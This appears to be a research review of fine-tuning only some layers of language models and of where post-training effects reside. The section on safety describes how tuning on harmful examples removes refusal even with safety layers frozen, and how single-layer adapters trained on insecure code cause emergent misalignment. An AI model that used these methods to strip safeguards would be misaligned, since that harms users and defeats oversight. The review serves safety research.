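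Scaling back post-training usually made instruction following worse, however. Every model with a reported change had a lower win rate on AlpacaEval at its best few-shot λ, and the full-strength instruct model usually had the highest win rate. Post-training therefore goes too far for few-shot tasks, but rarely for instruction following, which it is meant to produce. Some larger models lost little when scaled back from full strength. Llama 2 70B at λ = 0.625 lost at most 1 per cent of its win rate, in relative terms, and gained 5.9 per cent on the few-shot tasks.

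Overshoot could explain why tuning fewer layers gives better results on maths and knowledge, but it is a weak explanation for higher scores on MT-Bench. Partial adaptation shrinks the change in every layer equally, so it can't show whether some layers overshoot more than others.

The reset test allows a more direct comparison with partial tuning. When Hui and colleagues reset half of the matrices in their fully tuned 13B model, general ability rose from 47.2 to 49.2. That gain is about 70 per cent of half tuning's lead over full tuning, and it required no new training. On the 7B model, the same reset lowered general ability from 41.0 to 40.4 and the AlpacaEval win rate from 6.96 to 2.98. Overshoot may account for much of the lead on the larger model but not on the smaller one.

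### How strong were the baselines?

Beating full tuning means little if it had poor settings, and in the LISA experiments full tuning may have needed a lower learning rate than any Pan and colleagues tried. Their TinyLlama results also suggest a weak full-tuning baseline. GaLore, which compresses gradients but updates every layer, scored 2.61 on MT-Bench, above LISA's 2.57 and full tuning's 2.21, so freezing layers can't explain its lead. On the two 7B models, GaLore scored below full tuning, so those baselines were harder to beat.

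Judge noise could also explain LISA's small leads on the 7B models, but the ILA gains are too consistent to all be due to chance.

The evidence for half tuning's lead is stronger. The ability and knowledge tests don't rely on a judge, and five different random halves of the 7B model scored between 42.6 and 42.9 on general ability, against 41.0 for full tuning. Hui and colleagues also halved the learning rate for full tuning to see if it would help, but the ability score fell to 40.4 and the knowledge score to 13.7.

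Running full tuning at half the learning rate also tests whether half tuning does better only because it takes shorter steps. By the η√n estimate, training half of the weights at the same rate makes each step about 0.7 times as long. Full tuning takes longer steps than this at the normal rate and shorter steps at half the rate, and it did worse than half tuning in both cases. Hui and colleagues did not report results for full tuning above the normal rate. A higher rate might have improved it, since it did better at the normal rate than at half of it.

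Half tuning's lead on Llama 2 7B may be partly noise. Almost half of its 1.9-point lead on general ability comes from GSM8K, where the 5.5-point gap is only about 1.2 times its standard error. That estimate assumes a sample of 200 problems, which seems likely because all the GSM8K scores for the Llama 2 models are multiples of 0.5. Full tuning may also have needed more steps, as half tuning's shrinking lead on Llama 3.1 8B suggests.

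### Results that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Regularization | The lead shrinks with more training data, and disappears if full tuning stops when its held-out loss is lowest |
| Less forgetting | The lead appears mainly on skills the model had before tuning, and disappears when the training data include text that exercises those skills |
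| Overshoot | Scaling down the fully tuned model's change matches partial tuning |
| Weak baseline | The lead disappears after an equally wide search of learning rates and training lengths, with several seeds for both methods |

The weak-baseline test has to come first, because a baseline with poorly chosen hyperparameters can produce the same results as any of the other three explanations. For example, a learning rate that is too high causes both overshoot and forgetting. The learning-rate search should extend until the best rate for full tuning falls inside the range, not at its edge.

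Testing for overshoot is the easiest, because it needs only the base model and the fully tuned one. An experimenter can mix them at several values of λ, choose the best mixture on held-out questions, and compare it with the partially tuned model on both chat and knowledge tests. If the mixture does as well on both, the choice of layers isn't needed to explain the partially tuned model's advantage.

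## What happens to refusal and other safety behaviour when only some layers are trained?

Refusal of harmful requests seems to depend most on layers near the middle of the network, roughly where instruction tuning also works best. Freezing those layers while tuning an aligned model on ordinary data preserved most of its refusals, with little measured loss of performance on the new task. This protection fails when the new data contain many harmful examples. In separate experiments, a small adapter in one layer made a model misbehave broadly, but this effect doesn't appear in every model.

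### Locating the safety layers

Alignment tuning usually teaches a chat model to refuse harmful requests, and later tuning on new data can undo this even when the data are harmless. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the layers responsible in four chat models. They put 100 harmless and 100 harmful questions into the same template, so that every prompt ended with the same token. The vector at that token starts out identical for all questions and diverges as the layers add information about the question. For each layer ℓ, they measured how much further apart the vectors were for a harmless and a harmful question than for two harmless ones, averaged over 500 random draws:

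gap(ℓ) = average of [angle(harmless, harmful) − angle(harmless, other harmless)]

The gap was close to zero in the first few layers, widened in the middle layers and then levelled off. The pretrained versions of three of the models showed no such gap (no pretrained Phi-3 was available), so Li and colleagues attribute the gap to alignment tuning.

To find the exact boundaries, they multiplied the weights in a range of layers by a constant and counted how many of 721 harmless questions the model then refused. The questions contained dangerous-sounding verbs, such as "kill" in a question about killing a computer process. They chose the range that changed the count most. Llama 2 7B Chat normally refused 169 of the questions, and it refused 297 when the weights in layers 7 to 15 were multiplied by 1.15. It refused 268 when the range started at layer 8 and 189 when it started at layer 6. Adding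 layer 6 lowered the count by 108, a large drop for one layer, so the count may partly reflect how much the scaling disturbs the model in general.

The safety layers found this way are a block of five to nine neighbouring layers.

### What freezing them preserved

Li and colleagues then tuned each model on 1,000 ordinary conversations and counted how many of 520 harmful requests it answered. The table gives the percentage answered, with layers numbered from 1.

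| Model | Safety layers | Before tuning | Nothing frozen | Safety layers frozen | All earlier layers frozen | All later layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7–13 of 32 | 5.77 | 44.42 | 9.62 | 59.42 | 37.31 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 7–15 of 32 | 1.35 | 10.58 | 2.88 | 33.65 | 13.65 |
| Gemma 2B | 7–12 of 18 | 3.27 | 18.27 | 5.58 | 19.42 | 19.81 |
| Phi-3 mini | 12–16 of 32 | 0.77 | 40.00 | 7.12 | 34.04 | 35.12 |

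Freezing the safety layers limited the average rise to 3.5 percentage points, compared with 25.5 when nothing was frozen. The number of frozen parameters can't explain this, because in Llama 3 8B, freezing the 19 layers after the safety layers protected far less than freezing the seven safety layers. Freezing the same proportion of parameters, but choosing scattered "security-critical neurons" identified by an earlier group, also barely helped, with a harmful rate of 43.65 per cent on the same model.

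The damage from ordinary tuning may be exaggerated, though, because the learning rates ranged from 10⁻⁴ to 6×10⁻⁴, at least 20 times the rate Pan and colleagues used for full tuning in the LISA tests. Lower rates might have eroded refusal less and left less damage for layer freezing to prevent.

When preference tuning rewarded harmful answers, freezing also cut the harmful rate from 41.6 to 10.8 per cent on Llama 3 8B and by more than half on the other three models.

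### The cost to the new task

Freezing the safety layers caused little measured loss in performance. Li and colleagues compared the tuned models' answers with reference answers to 500 held-out examples, using Rouge-L, a measure of word overlap. Across three kinds of training data, the models with frozen safety layers scored higher than the fully tuned models in 10 of 12 comparisons, averaging 0.291 against 0.281. Their AlpacaEval 2 scores were within 0.5 points of the fully tuned models' scores.

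These results are only limited reassurance, because tuning may have had little to add. The models were already chat assistants, and the data were mostly general and financial conversations. Without Rouge-L scores for the untuned models, we can't calculate how much of full tuning's gain the partial tuning recovered. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) argues that freezing safety parameters inherently limits how well a model adapts. Maths would be a harder test, because the OLMo2 models learned it best from layers that largely overlap in depth with the safety layers.

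### Harmful data and newer models

Freezing the safety layers protects refusal less well when the training data contains more harmful examples. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,000 ordinary examples and 50 harmful ones, the model answered 7.9 per cent of harmful requests with its safety layers frozen and 26.0 per cent without freezing. With 200 harmful examples, the rates were 68.3 and 93.5 per cent.

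Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, ran a harsher test on six newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They assumed an attacker who knows which layers are frozen and tunes the rest only on harmful examples. In each model, they froze every layer from the input to a depth they had measured for that model, which ranged from half to five-sixths of the network. After tuning on 100 harmful examples, refusal fell from over 90 per cent to 3 per cent or less on all six models, about as low as when no layers were frozen.

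They also froze the safety layers that Li and colleagues had published for the four original models. The refusal rate fell to between 0 and 19 per cent, no better than after freezing the same number of layers elsewhere. This is compatible with the earlier results, because freezing the safety layers had helped mainly when models were fine-tuned on ordinary data, which doesn't push a model to stop refusing.

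In the harsher test, a second model, Llama Guard, judged fewer answers unsafe when the chosen layers were frozen. Freezing the same number of other layers made almost no difference. Many of the additional answers judged safe complied in tone but included a legal or ethical warning, so counting only refusals understates how much safety behaviour freezing preserved.

With only a few harmful examples in the training data, freezing some layers kept refusal near its original level on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B and partly preserved it on two other models. When 5 per cent of a mixed training set was harmful, Llama 3.1 8B still refused 74 to 92 per cent of harmful requests, but at 15 per cent it refused only 8 to 14 per cent. Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing protects against harmful examples included by accident, but not against someone who chooses how many to include.

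### Other layers can undo refusal

To find where the damage was, Lee and colleagues ran the original and damaged models on the same text and copied the original's vectors into the damaged model at a single layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying them at about layer 16 restored refusal. They then froze the first 18 layers and repeated the attack. Copying at layers up to 25 now restored little refusal, and it returned only at layer 28 or 29. Tuning had caused the same loss of refusal by changing later layers.

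Training only the first four layers reduced refusal to 32 per cent or less on all six models. Training only the last four removed most refusals on five models, but OLMo 2 13B still refused 57 to 69 per cent of requests. Training only the last layers had worked poorly for maths, but it was usually enough to suppress refusal. Suppressing a behaviour may be easier than learning one, because a change anywhere along the path from the question to the answer can interrupt it.

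### Keeping refusal is not the same as creating it

The freezing experiments start with a model that already refuses harmful requests. They test whether refusal survives when the safety layers are frozen and other layers change, so they don't show that training the safety layers of a pretrained model would create refusal. Those layers may depend on what earlier layers extract from the question, and on later layers to turn the result into a refusal. None of these experiments ran the direct test, which would train only layers 7 to 15 of the pretrained Llama 2 7B on examples of refusal and compare the result with full tuning.

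The closest evidence comes from swapping layers rather than training them. Li and colleagues replaced layers 17 to 32 of the pretrained Llama 3 8B with those of its instruction-tuned version and asked the resulting model 100 harmful questions. The average score GPT-4o gave the answers for coherence and detail rose from 1.88 to 3.19 out of 5, but the model showed no tendency to refuse. Replacing the first half of the layers instead, which includes the safety layers, raised the score only to 2.03.

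Conversational skill and refusal therefore seem partly separable, with much of the skill coming from the second half of the network. The refusal rate of the model with only the first half aligned is missing. A high rate would be evidence that the first half can produce refusal with an unaligned second half, while a low rate would suggest that refusal needs both halves to be aligned.

### Broad misalignment from one layer

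Betley and colleagues (2025) found that tuning a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code could make it give violent or extremist answers to unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats this emergent misalignment as distinct from refusing less, because the harmful behaviour spreads far beyond the training data.

Pepe and Tipirneni (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget*, tested whether training a single layer was enough to cause misalignment. They trained LoRA adapters on the insecure-code data in one layer at a time of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an aligned coding model with 64 layers. GPT-4o then scored the model's answers to open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, for alignment and coherence.

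| Trained layer | Depth | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 33% | Strong |
| 31 | 48% | Moderate |
| 41 | 64% | Strong |
| 51 | 80% | Almost none |

Every adapter also made the model less coherent, and the one in layer 21 often produced unrequested code. Pepe and Tipirneni read some of the answers themselves to check that the misalignment was real. They present scatter plots but no misalignment rates, so the strength of the effect can't be compared precisely with that of tuning all layers.

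An even smaller change can produce the effect. Turner and colleagues (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) and Soligo and colleagues (2025) observed it with a single rank-1 adapter, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Such an adapter on one feed-forward matrix of Llama 2 7B would have 15,104 parameters, about two millionths of the model.

Pepe and Tipirneni also averaged the change that each single-layer adapter made and used the result as a steering vector for the untuned model. Steering produced similar misaligned answers for three of the four layers, but when it matched the adapter's level of misalignment, the model was less coherent than with the adapter. They suggest that the behaviour involves more than one direction and perhaps several layers.

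Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared a coding model's vectors before alignment tuning, after it, and after training on insecure code. The misaligned model's vectors resembled the aligned model's in the early layers, but moved towards the pretrained model's from the middle layers onwards. He interprets this as the erosion of earlier alignment. As with the OLMo2 vectors, we can't tell from this drift which layers' weights caused it.

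Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, found another parallel between emergent misalignment and the loss of refusal. They reduced emergent misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by up to 95 per cent by penalizing changes in a few internal features, measured after layer 20. The misalignment returned with prolonged tuning, and their evidence suggests that it returned through other features or layers.

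### Does a small adapter reproduce full tuning here?

A one-layer adapter may cause misalignment that full tuning would not. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), broad misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fell close to zero as LoRA rank rose from 1 to 64, and full tuning produced almost none. As rank rose, the model more often wrote insecure code, which was the skill in its training data. One explanation is that a small adapter can't learn the narrow skill precisely and changes the model's general behaviour instead.

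*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025) proposes a similar explanation but reports a different pattern, with misalignment peaking at about rank 50 across ranks from 2 to 512. The single-layer results fit this pattern better, since rank 32 generally had a stronger effect than rank 4. If full tuning causes little misalignment, the single-layer effect is a by-product of restricted training and provides little evidence about how full tuning works.

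Emergent misalignment also varies between models and datasets. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and mainly in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. A result from one 32-billion-parameter coding model is therefore weak evidence about where safety behaviour lies in language models generally.

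### Comparing the depths

The safety layers begin 19 to 34 per cent of the way through the network and end at 41 to 67 per cent. Instruction tuning, mostly on maths and classification, worked best at about 20 to 60 per cent. The single-layer adapters caused strong misalignment at 33 and 64 per cent, but that experiment didn't include any layer in the first third. All three ranges include middle layers, and training a late layer had weak effects on both maths and emergent misalignment.

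This overlap doesn't mean that the same weights are responsible. With the safety layers frozen, the model kept refusing while its other layers adapted to new conversations, so that easy task didn't require changing the safety layers. The evidence for the safety layers also comes from freezing layers, while the evidence for the other two ranges comes from training them. When researchers trained a few layers to remove refusal, the first four and the last four usually both worked, so the middle layers had no special role in removing it.

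## Does success with a few layers show where the effects of post-training reside?

Success with a few layers shows that changing those layers can produce a behaviour, but not where full tuning makes its changes or that other layers couldn't produce the behaviour too. Researchers who compared base models directly with their tuned versions found that where the changes are depends on the behaviour, and that changes in late layers often work only in combination with earlier ones.

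### Three claims about a set of layers

Let S be a set of layers, such as layers 7 to 12 of a 32-layer model. The statement that post-training "happens in S" can mean three things.

| Claim | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Training only S reaches the full-tuning score | Freeze everything except S |
| Necessity | No training that leaves S unchanged reaches that score | Freeze S and train everything else |
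| Storage | When every layer trains, the changes that produce the behaviour end up in S | Copy S's tuned weights into the base model, or reset S in the tuned model |

Most partial-tuning experiments test whether training a few layers is sufficient to reproduce full tuning. A few test whether particular layers are necessary, as Shi and colleagues did when they froze the first or last modules of Llama 2 7B. Fewer still test where full tuning stores its effects, and researchers sometimes infer this from a test of sufficiency. For example, Zhao and colleagues suggest that what supervised tuning adds to OLMo2 resides mainly in the middle layers, and they test this by training one segment of the network at a time. But a segment can train well regardless of where full tuning makes its changes, and in OLMo2 full tuning changes the late layers most.

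If copying S's tuned weights into the base model reproduces the behaviour, then some setting of S's weights is enough, although training S alone might not reach it. But such a setting can exist even when copying the tuned weights doesn't reproduce the behaviour, as a very small network shows.

### A network with two weights

Take a network with one weight in each of two layers, y = w₂w₁x. Both weights start at 1, so the network returns its input. The target is to return twice the input. The loss is ½(w₂w₁ − 2)², which is zero for any two weights whose product is 2.

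If only w₁ trains, w₂ stays at 1 and w₁ rises to 2. If only w₂ trains, the values are the other way round. If both train by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, they change at these rates:

dw₁/dt = (2 − w₂w₁)·w₂

dw₂/dt = (2 − w₂w₁)·w₁

The rate for w₁ times w₁ equals the rate for w₂ times w₂, so w₁² and w₂² always grow at the same speed. The weights start equal, so they stay equal, and they stop when both reach √2.

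| Weights trained | w₁ | w₂ | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only w₁ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Only w₂ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |

Training either w₁ or w₂ alone recovers the whole gain, so w₁ is sufficient but not necessary. Full tuning changes both weights by the same amount, so it doesn't store the effect in w₁ alone. Copying either tuned weight into the starting network gives a slope of 1.41, or 0.41 of the gain. The 0.17 left after counting both contributions appears only when both tuned weights are present, so it doesn't belong to either layer.

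Full tuning can also store the effect in different places for reasons unrelated to the task, such as the starting weights and the optimizer. Suppose the weights start at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2. The network still returns its input, but gradient flow now ends at about 0.93 and 2.15, so w₁ grows by 86 per cent and w₂ by only 7 per cent. An optimizer that moves both weights by equal steps, roughly as Adam does, ends at 0.85 and 2.35 instead. The starting behaviour, the data and the final behaviour are the same in both cases.

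### When training only the late layer must fail

Now suppose the network has two inputs. The first layer computes h = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ and the second computes y = wh. The weights start at a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0 and w = 1, so the first layer discards x₂. The target is x₁ + x₂.

Training only w cannot succeed, because the output is always a multiple of x₁. If the inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the best value of w is its starting value of 1, so the mean squared error stays at 1 and the recovered share is 0. A higher learning rate, a longer run or more layers after the first would not help. Training only a₂ solves the problem, so training the first layer is both necessary and sufficient here.

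Transformers rarely lose information this completely, because each layer adds to the running vector instead of replacing it. In a milder and more likely version, the early layers don't compute something the task needs, and the last few layers lack the depth to compute it themselves. *DiaBlo* (2025) trained eight neighbouring layers of Llama 3 8B at a time on GSM8K, updating only blocks along the diagonal of each weight matrix, and its results fit this explanation.

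| Layers trained | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1–8 | 60.67% |
| 9–16 | 58.92% |
| 17–24 | 40.47% |
| 25–32 | 31.63% |

The two earliest blocks share no layers, yet their scores differ by less than chance could produce on 1,319 problems. Neither block is therefore necessary for a score of about 60 per cent. The two late blocks did much worse, even though all four contain the same number of layers. (In the larger OLMo2 models, by contrast, training only the first fifth of the layers gave poor results.)

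### What success and failure establish

When training only a few layers matches full tuning, it shows that the frozen layers, with their pretrained weights, already compute most of what the behaviour requires. The result is evidence about the pretrained model as much as about the trained layers. A single successful run is also enough to show that none of the frozen layers had to change for the model to reach that score.

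A failure is harder to interpret, because the trained layers might be unable to produce the behaviour, or the learning rate might be too low, the adapter too small or the run too short. If the failure persists after a thorough search of these settings, something outside S has to change, but the result doesn't show what. Training only the last layers would fail in the same way whether the missing computation belonged in layer 3 or layer 12.

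### The case for localization

The best argument for localization is that very different experiments found similar depths to matter. Middle layers worked best for maths in OLMo2, for lowering the DPO loss and for RL on a single layer, and the safety layers lie at a similar depth. This agreement would be surprising if every layer were equally suitable.

The rankings by Shi and colleagues are more direct evidence of where the effects are stored than training a few layers from scratch, because their method trains every module and then measures which changes keep the loss low. The rankings barely changed with the dataset, and they don't seem to be a by-product of LoRA. When the researchers ranked the modules of Llama 2 7B using changes from full tuning instead, the top 75 per cent had a Jaccard similarity of 0.80 to 0.86 with the LoRA ranking for the same dataset. By the earlier conversion, the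 two rankings share 37 to 43 of the 56 lowest modules, compared with 14 by chance. But the top set includes three-quarters of the network, so it doesn't show that the effects reside in a narrow location.

Successes with a single layer look more impressive than successes with a few. One new layer at the start of the network matched full DPO's win rates, and one rank-1 adapter was enough to cause broad misalignment. *Dominant-Layer ZO* (2026) trained each of the 36 layers of Qwen3 8B on its own with zeroth-order optimization, which estimates the gradient by making small random changes to the weights and comparing the losses. Layer 6 scored highest on two of three tasks and tied with six other layers on the third.

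The same researchers found that layers differed much less when trained with ordinary gradients. How much one layer stands out therefore depends partly on the optimizer, as the location of the change did in the network with two weights. The single-layer successes also occur at different places in the model, since the DPO adapter goes before the first layer while the RL result favours the middle. These experiments suggest that training particular layers with particular methods can be enough, but they don't show where the effects of post-training are stored.

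### The case for distribution

Tuning works with many different sets of layers. Half Fine-Tuning did about equally well with any of five random halves of the weights, and LISA's results varied little with which layers it drew at random. On MT-Bench, two sets with no weights in common each recovered most of the gain. Freezing the layers where damage to refusal had appeared only moved the damage to later layers.

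Resampling which weight to train also works in the network with two weights. If we train w₁ for a while, then w₂, and so on until the loss reaches zero, we end at a pair whose product is 2, and which pair we reach depends on the order of the draws. LISA succeeds, as we would expect if the full-size model also has many solutions and the training procedure determines which one it reaches.

This is strong evidence that no particular layer has to change, but it doesn't show that full tuning spreads its effect evenly across layers. If w₁ starts at 0.5 and w₂ at 2, training w₂ alone succeeds by raising it to 4, but full tuning mostly changes w₁.

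The evidence also depends on how demanding the test is. Most of the interchangeable sets were found using MT-Bench, where small changes to a model can raise its score a lot. The choice of layers or attention heads mattered much more for maths.

### Does localization predict where editing works?

Researchers who edit facts in language models have examined the same problem. They often locate a fact, change the model there, and treat a successful edit as confirmation that they found the right place. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the two steps are related.

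Hase and colleagues located facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then copies vectors from a run without noise into the noisy run, a few layers at a time, and measures how much each copy restores the right answer. After tracing a fact, they used an editing method called ROME, which changes one feed-forward matrix, to make the model give a false answer.

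Tracing results were almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. Across 652 facts, the tracing effect at layer 6, ROME's default, had a correlation of −0.13 with the success of an edit there, and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. At every layer tested except the last, ROME achieved on average more than 96 per cent of the largest possible increase in the false answer's probability.

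Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and tuning one layer or five neighbouring layers with Adam. At best, tracing explained about 3 percentage points more of the variation in editing success. They suggest that many layers could store a fact, though only some happen to, and that an edit to another layer can override it. Their tests used short factual prompts and models with at most 6 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for broader behaviours or larger models.

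### The truthfulness experiment

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied a case closer to alignment tuning. They used Alpaca 7B, an instruction-tuned model with 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. They picked the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to each head's output made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standard, this would count as locating truthfulness in the 16 heads.

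Wang and Veitch then trained the edits instead of calculating them from averages. They used a preference-tuning loss similar to DPO's and rank-1 LoRA adapters that could change the model only through the chosen heads. The 16 selected heads now did about as well as adapters on all the heads, but 16 random heads often did just as well. They also trained 24 random heads one at a time, and five matched the result of tuning all the heads, though none of the five had stood out in the original search. If those 24 are typical, about 200 of the model's heads could each match that result alone, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 95 to 415.

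(A single-head edit is broader than it sounds. It changes the output of one head, but its strength depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in that layer.)

The random heads looked useless with fixed vectors but effective after training, so a weak intervention can make one location look special. Wang and Veitch also raised the learning rate as they trained fewer heads, from 10⁻⁴ for all heads to 5×10⁻⁴ for 16 and 2×10⁻³ for one. Most matched comparisons of layers did not adjust the learning rate this way.

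Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit alone provides little or no evidence that a location encodes the behaviour. They accept that it shows editing there is sufficient to change the behaviour, but see no useful sense in which a behaviour is localized somewhere that works no better than a random choice. The same standard applies to layers, and few partial-tuning experiments include enough random sets of layers to meet it. However, their test covers only one behaviour in one model. On GSM8K, random heads did much worse than selected ones, so fewer locations may work for skills that require more computation.

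### Copying activations from a tuned model

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, offers evidence of another kind, because the experiment involves no training. Chaudhury compared Llama 3.2 1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs of answers from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic, in which human judges had marked one answer as better. The measure was the difference in log-probability between the two answers:

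Δ log p = log p(better answer) − log p(worse answer)

For each of the 16 layers, Chaudhury copied the tuned model's activations (the vectors the layer produces) into the base model at that layer only, and measured how much Δ log p rose. The increase was concentrated in a few middle layers and peaked at layer 8, counting from 0. At layer 9, copying only the four main directions of variation had almost the same effect as copying the full activations. Chaudhury concludes that alignment is localized and low-dimensional.

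The activations at layer 8 depend on every layer up to that point. Copying them shows that the effect is present by layer 8, but not which weights produced it. If full tuning had changed only the first three layers, the effect would still be present there.

The small effects near the output are also hard to explain. If the copied activations are the complete running vectors, copying them after the last layer should give almost the tuned model's own output. A small effect there would mean that the tuned model prefers the better answers barely more than the base model does. The peak in the middle layers would then come from a hybrid of the two models that behaves like neither.

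Chaudhury's regression is not clear support either. It related the gain from copying to the size of the activation difference at each layer. Only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient, −0.18, so a larger difference there went with a smaller gain.

Chaudhury acknowledges that the experiment covers one model family and a subset of one dataset. The kind of training is also uncertain, since the paper describes the tuned model as preference-tuned in some places but describes supervised tuning in its methods.

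Activation differences can also depend on the input text. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared Gemma 2 9B with its instruction-tuned version. On web text, the two models had similar activations at corresponding depths, but on instructions they differed in the later layers. A researcher who used only web text might have concluded that instruction tuning changed very little.

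### Swapping parts of base and tuned models

Joining the early layers of one model to the late layers of another is a better test of where post-training's effects are stored, because it moves the weights themselves. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) did this with open models and their post-trained versions. On one task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors could distinguish the two, but the models could not do so in their own answers. Post-training made those answers worse on average. In the two models with published checkpoints from each training stage, the weights responsible for the decline were in the early layers.

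The other main task was to judge whether statements, including negated ones, were true. Several base models answered poorly, and post-training corrected this through changes to weights in the middle layers. The two effects of post-training were therefore in different places, and finding one would not have shown where the other was.

Laubrock also shows that weights and activations can suggest different locations for a change. In the authorship task, the responsible weights were in the early layers, but from the middle of the network onwards, the difference between checkpoints was in the vectors for the tokens after the text, where the question appears. An experimenter who copied only activations could easily have concluded that the change was in later layers than the weights that caused it.

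*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) gives stronger evidence that the effects of post-training reside in the middle layers. Its experiments swapped attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, between versions of Tulu and OLMo. Swapping a middle band of layers transferred 72–73% of a post-training difference in Tulu and 61–62% in OLMo. For each model, none of twenty random sets of six layers from outside the suspected circuit transferred as much as 30%.

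The shares transferred by different layers don't add up. In Tulu, the middle band transferred about 0.7 on its own and one further layer transferred 0.64 to 0.68, but together they transferred only 0.88 to 0.89, well below the sum of about 1.4. The two locations are probably part of the same pathway, so that changing either one redirects much of what passes through both. A score of 0.7 for the middle band therefore doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the effect resides there and 30 per cent elsewhere.

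### Retraining the weights that full training changed

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) tested both where the changes from full RL are stored and whether training there is sufficient. It identified the sparse set of weights that full RL had changed, then returned to the starting model and trained only those. With the same algorithm, settings and number of steps, the resulting model matched or slightly exceeded the performance of the fully trained one and had nearly the same weights.

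In this case, the researchers chose the weights that had changed, so the effects of training are stored there by definition. Retraining showed that these weights were also sufficient. But finding them required a complete run of full RL, and because the set consists of individual weights, its success doesn't single out any layers. Other sets might also work, since random masks have matched LoRA on several tasks.

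### Do late changes depend on earlier ones?

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured how far the changes in a tuned model's late layers depend on its early layers. (This is not the Zhou behind IFEval.) The experiment split each model about 60 per cent of the way through and combined the early layers of the base or tuned model with the late layers of either. It looked at the first token on which the two models disagreed, and measured how much the logit of the tuned model's choice exceeded that of the base model's choice. The dependence is the difference between two effects:

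dependence = (gain from tuned late layers after tuned early layers) − (gain from tuned late layers after base early layers)

A dependence of zero means the late change works equally well without the tuned early layers. The two-weight network has a dependence of (2 − 1.41) − (1.41 − 1) = 0.17.

Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the tuned late layers added 2.44 logits when they followed the tuned early layers but only 0.76, less than a third as much, when they followed the base model's early layers. The late layers had a larger effect after the tuned early layers in all five pairs. An experiment that localized instruction following to the late layers of one of these models would have missed the earlier changes that much of this effect depends on.

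By contrast, the late layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned for maths, worked without any changes to the early layers. They added 3.28 logits when they followed OpenMath2's own early layers and 3.43 when they followed the base model's. This seems to conflict with the poor maths scores from training only the last layers, but the late layers in this test make up about 40 per cent of the network, and the test measures the choice of one token, not a complete solution.

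Zhou then tested whether the same behaviour can divide differently between early and late layers. Two sets of LoRA runs were trained on identical answers in four formats, such as plain text and JSON. The prompts requested the format in ordinary words in one set and with an invented code that had no prior meaning in the other. Both sets used the same data, number of training steps and adapter rank. Learning the codes made the late layers more dependent in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 5.56 logits for Qwen3 4B and 4.18 for Llama 3.1 8B.

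This is probably because the pretrained early layers already recognise an ordinary request for JSON but have to learn what an invented code means. If so, which layers must change depends on both the behaviour being taught and what the pretrained model can already do. The same behaviour could then appear localised to a few layers in one model and spread across many in another.
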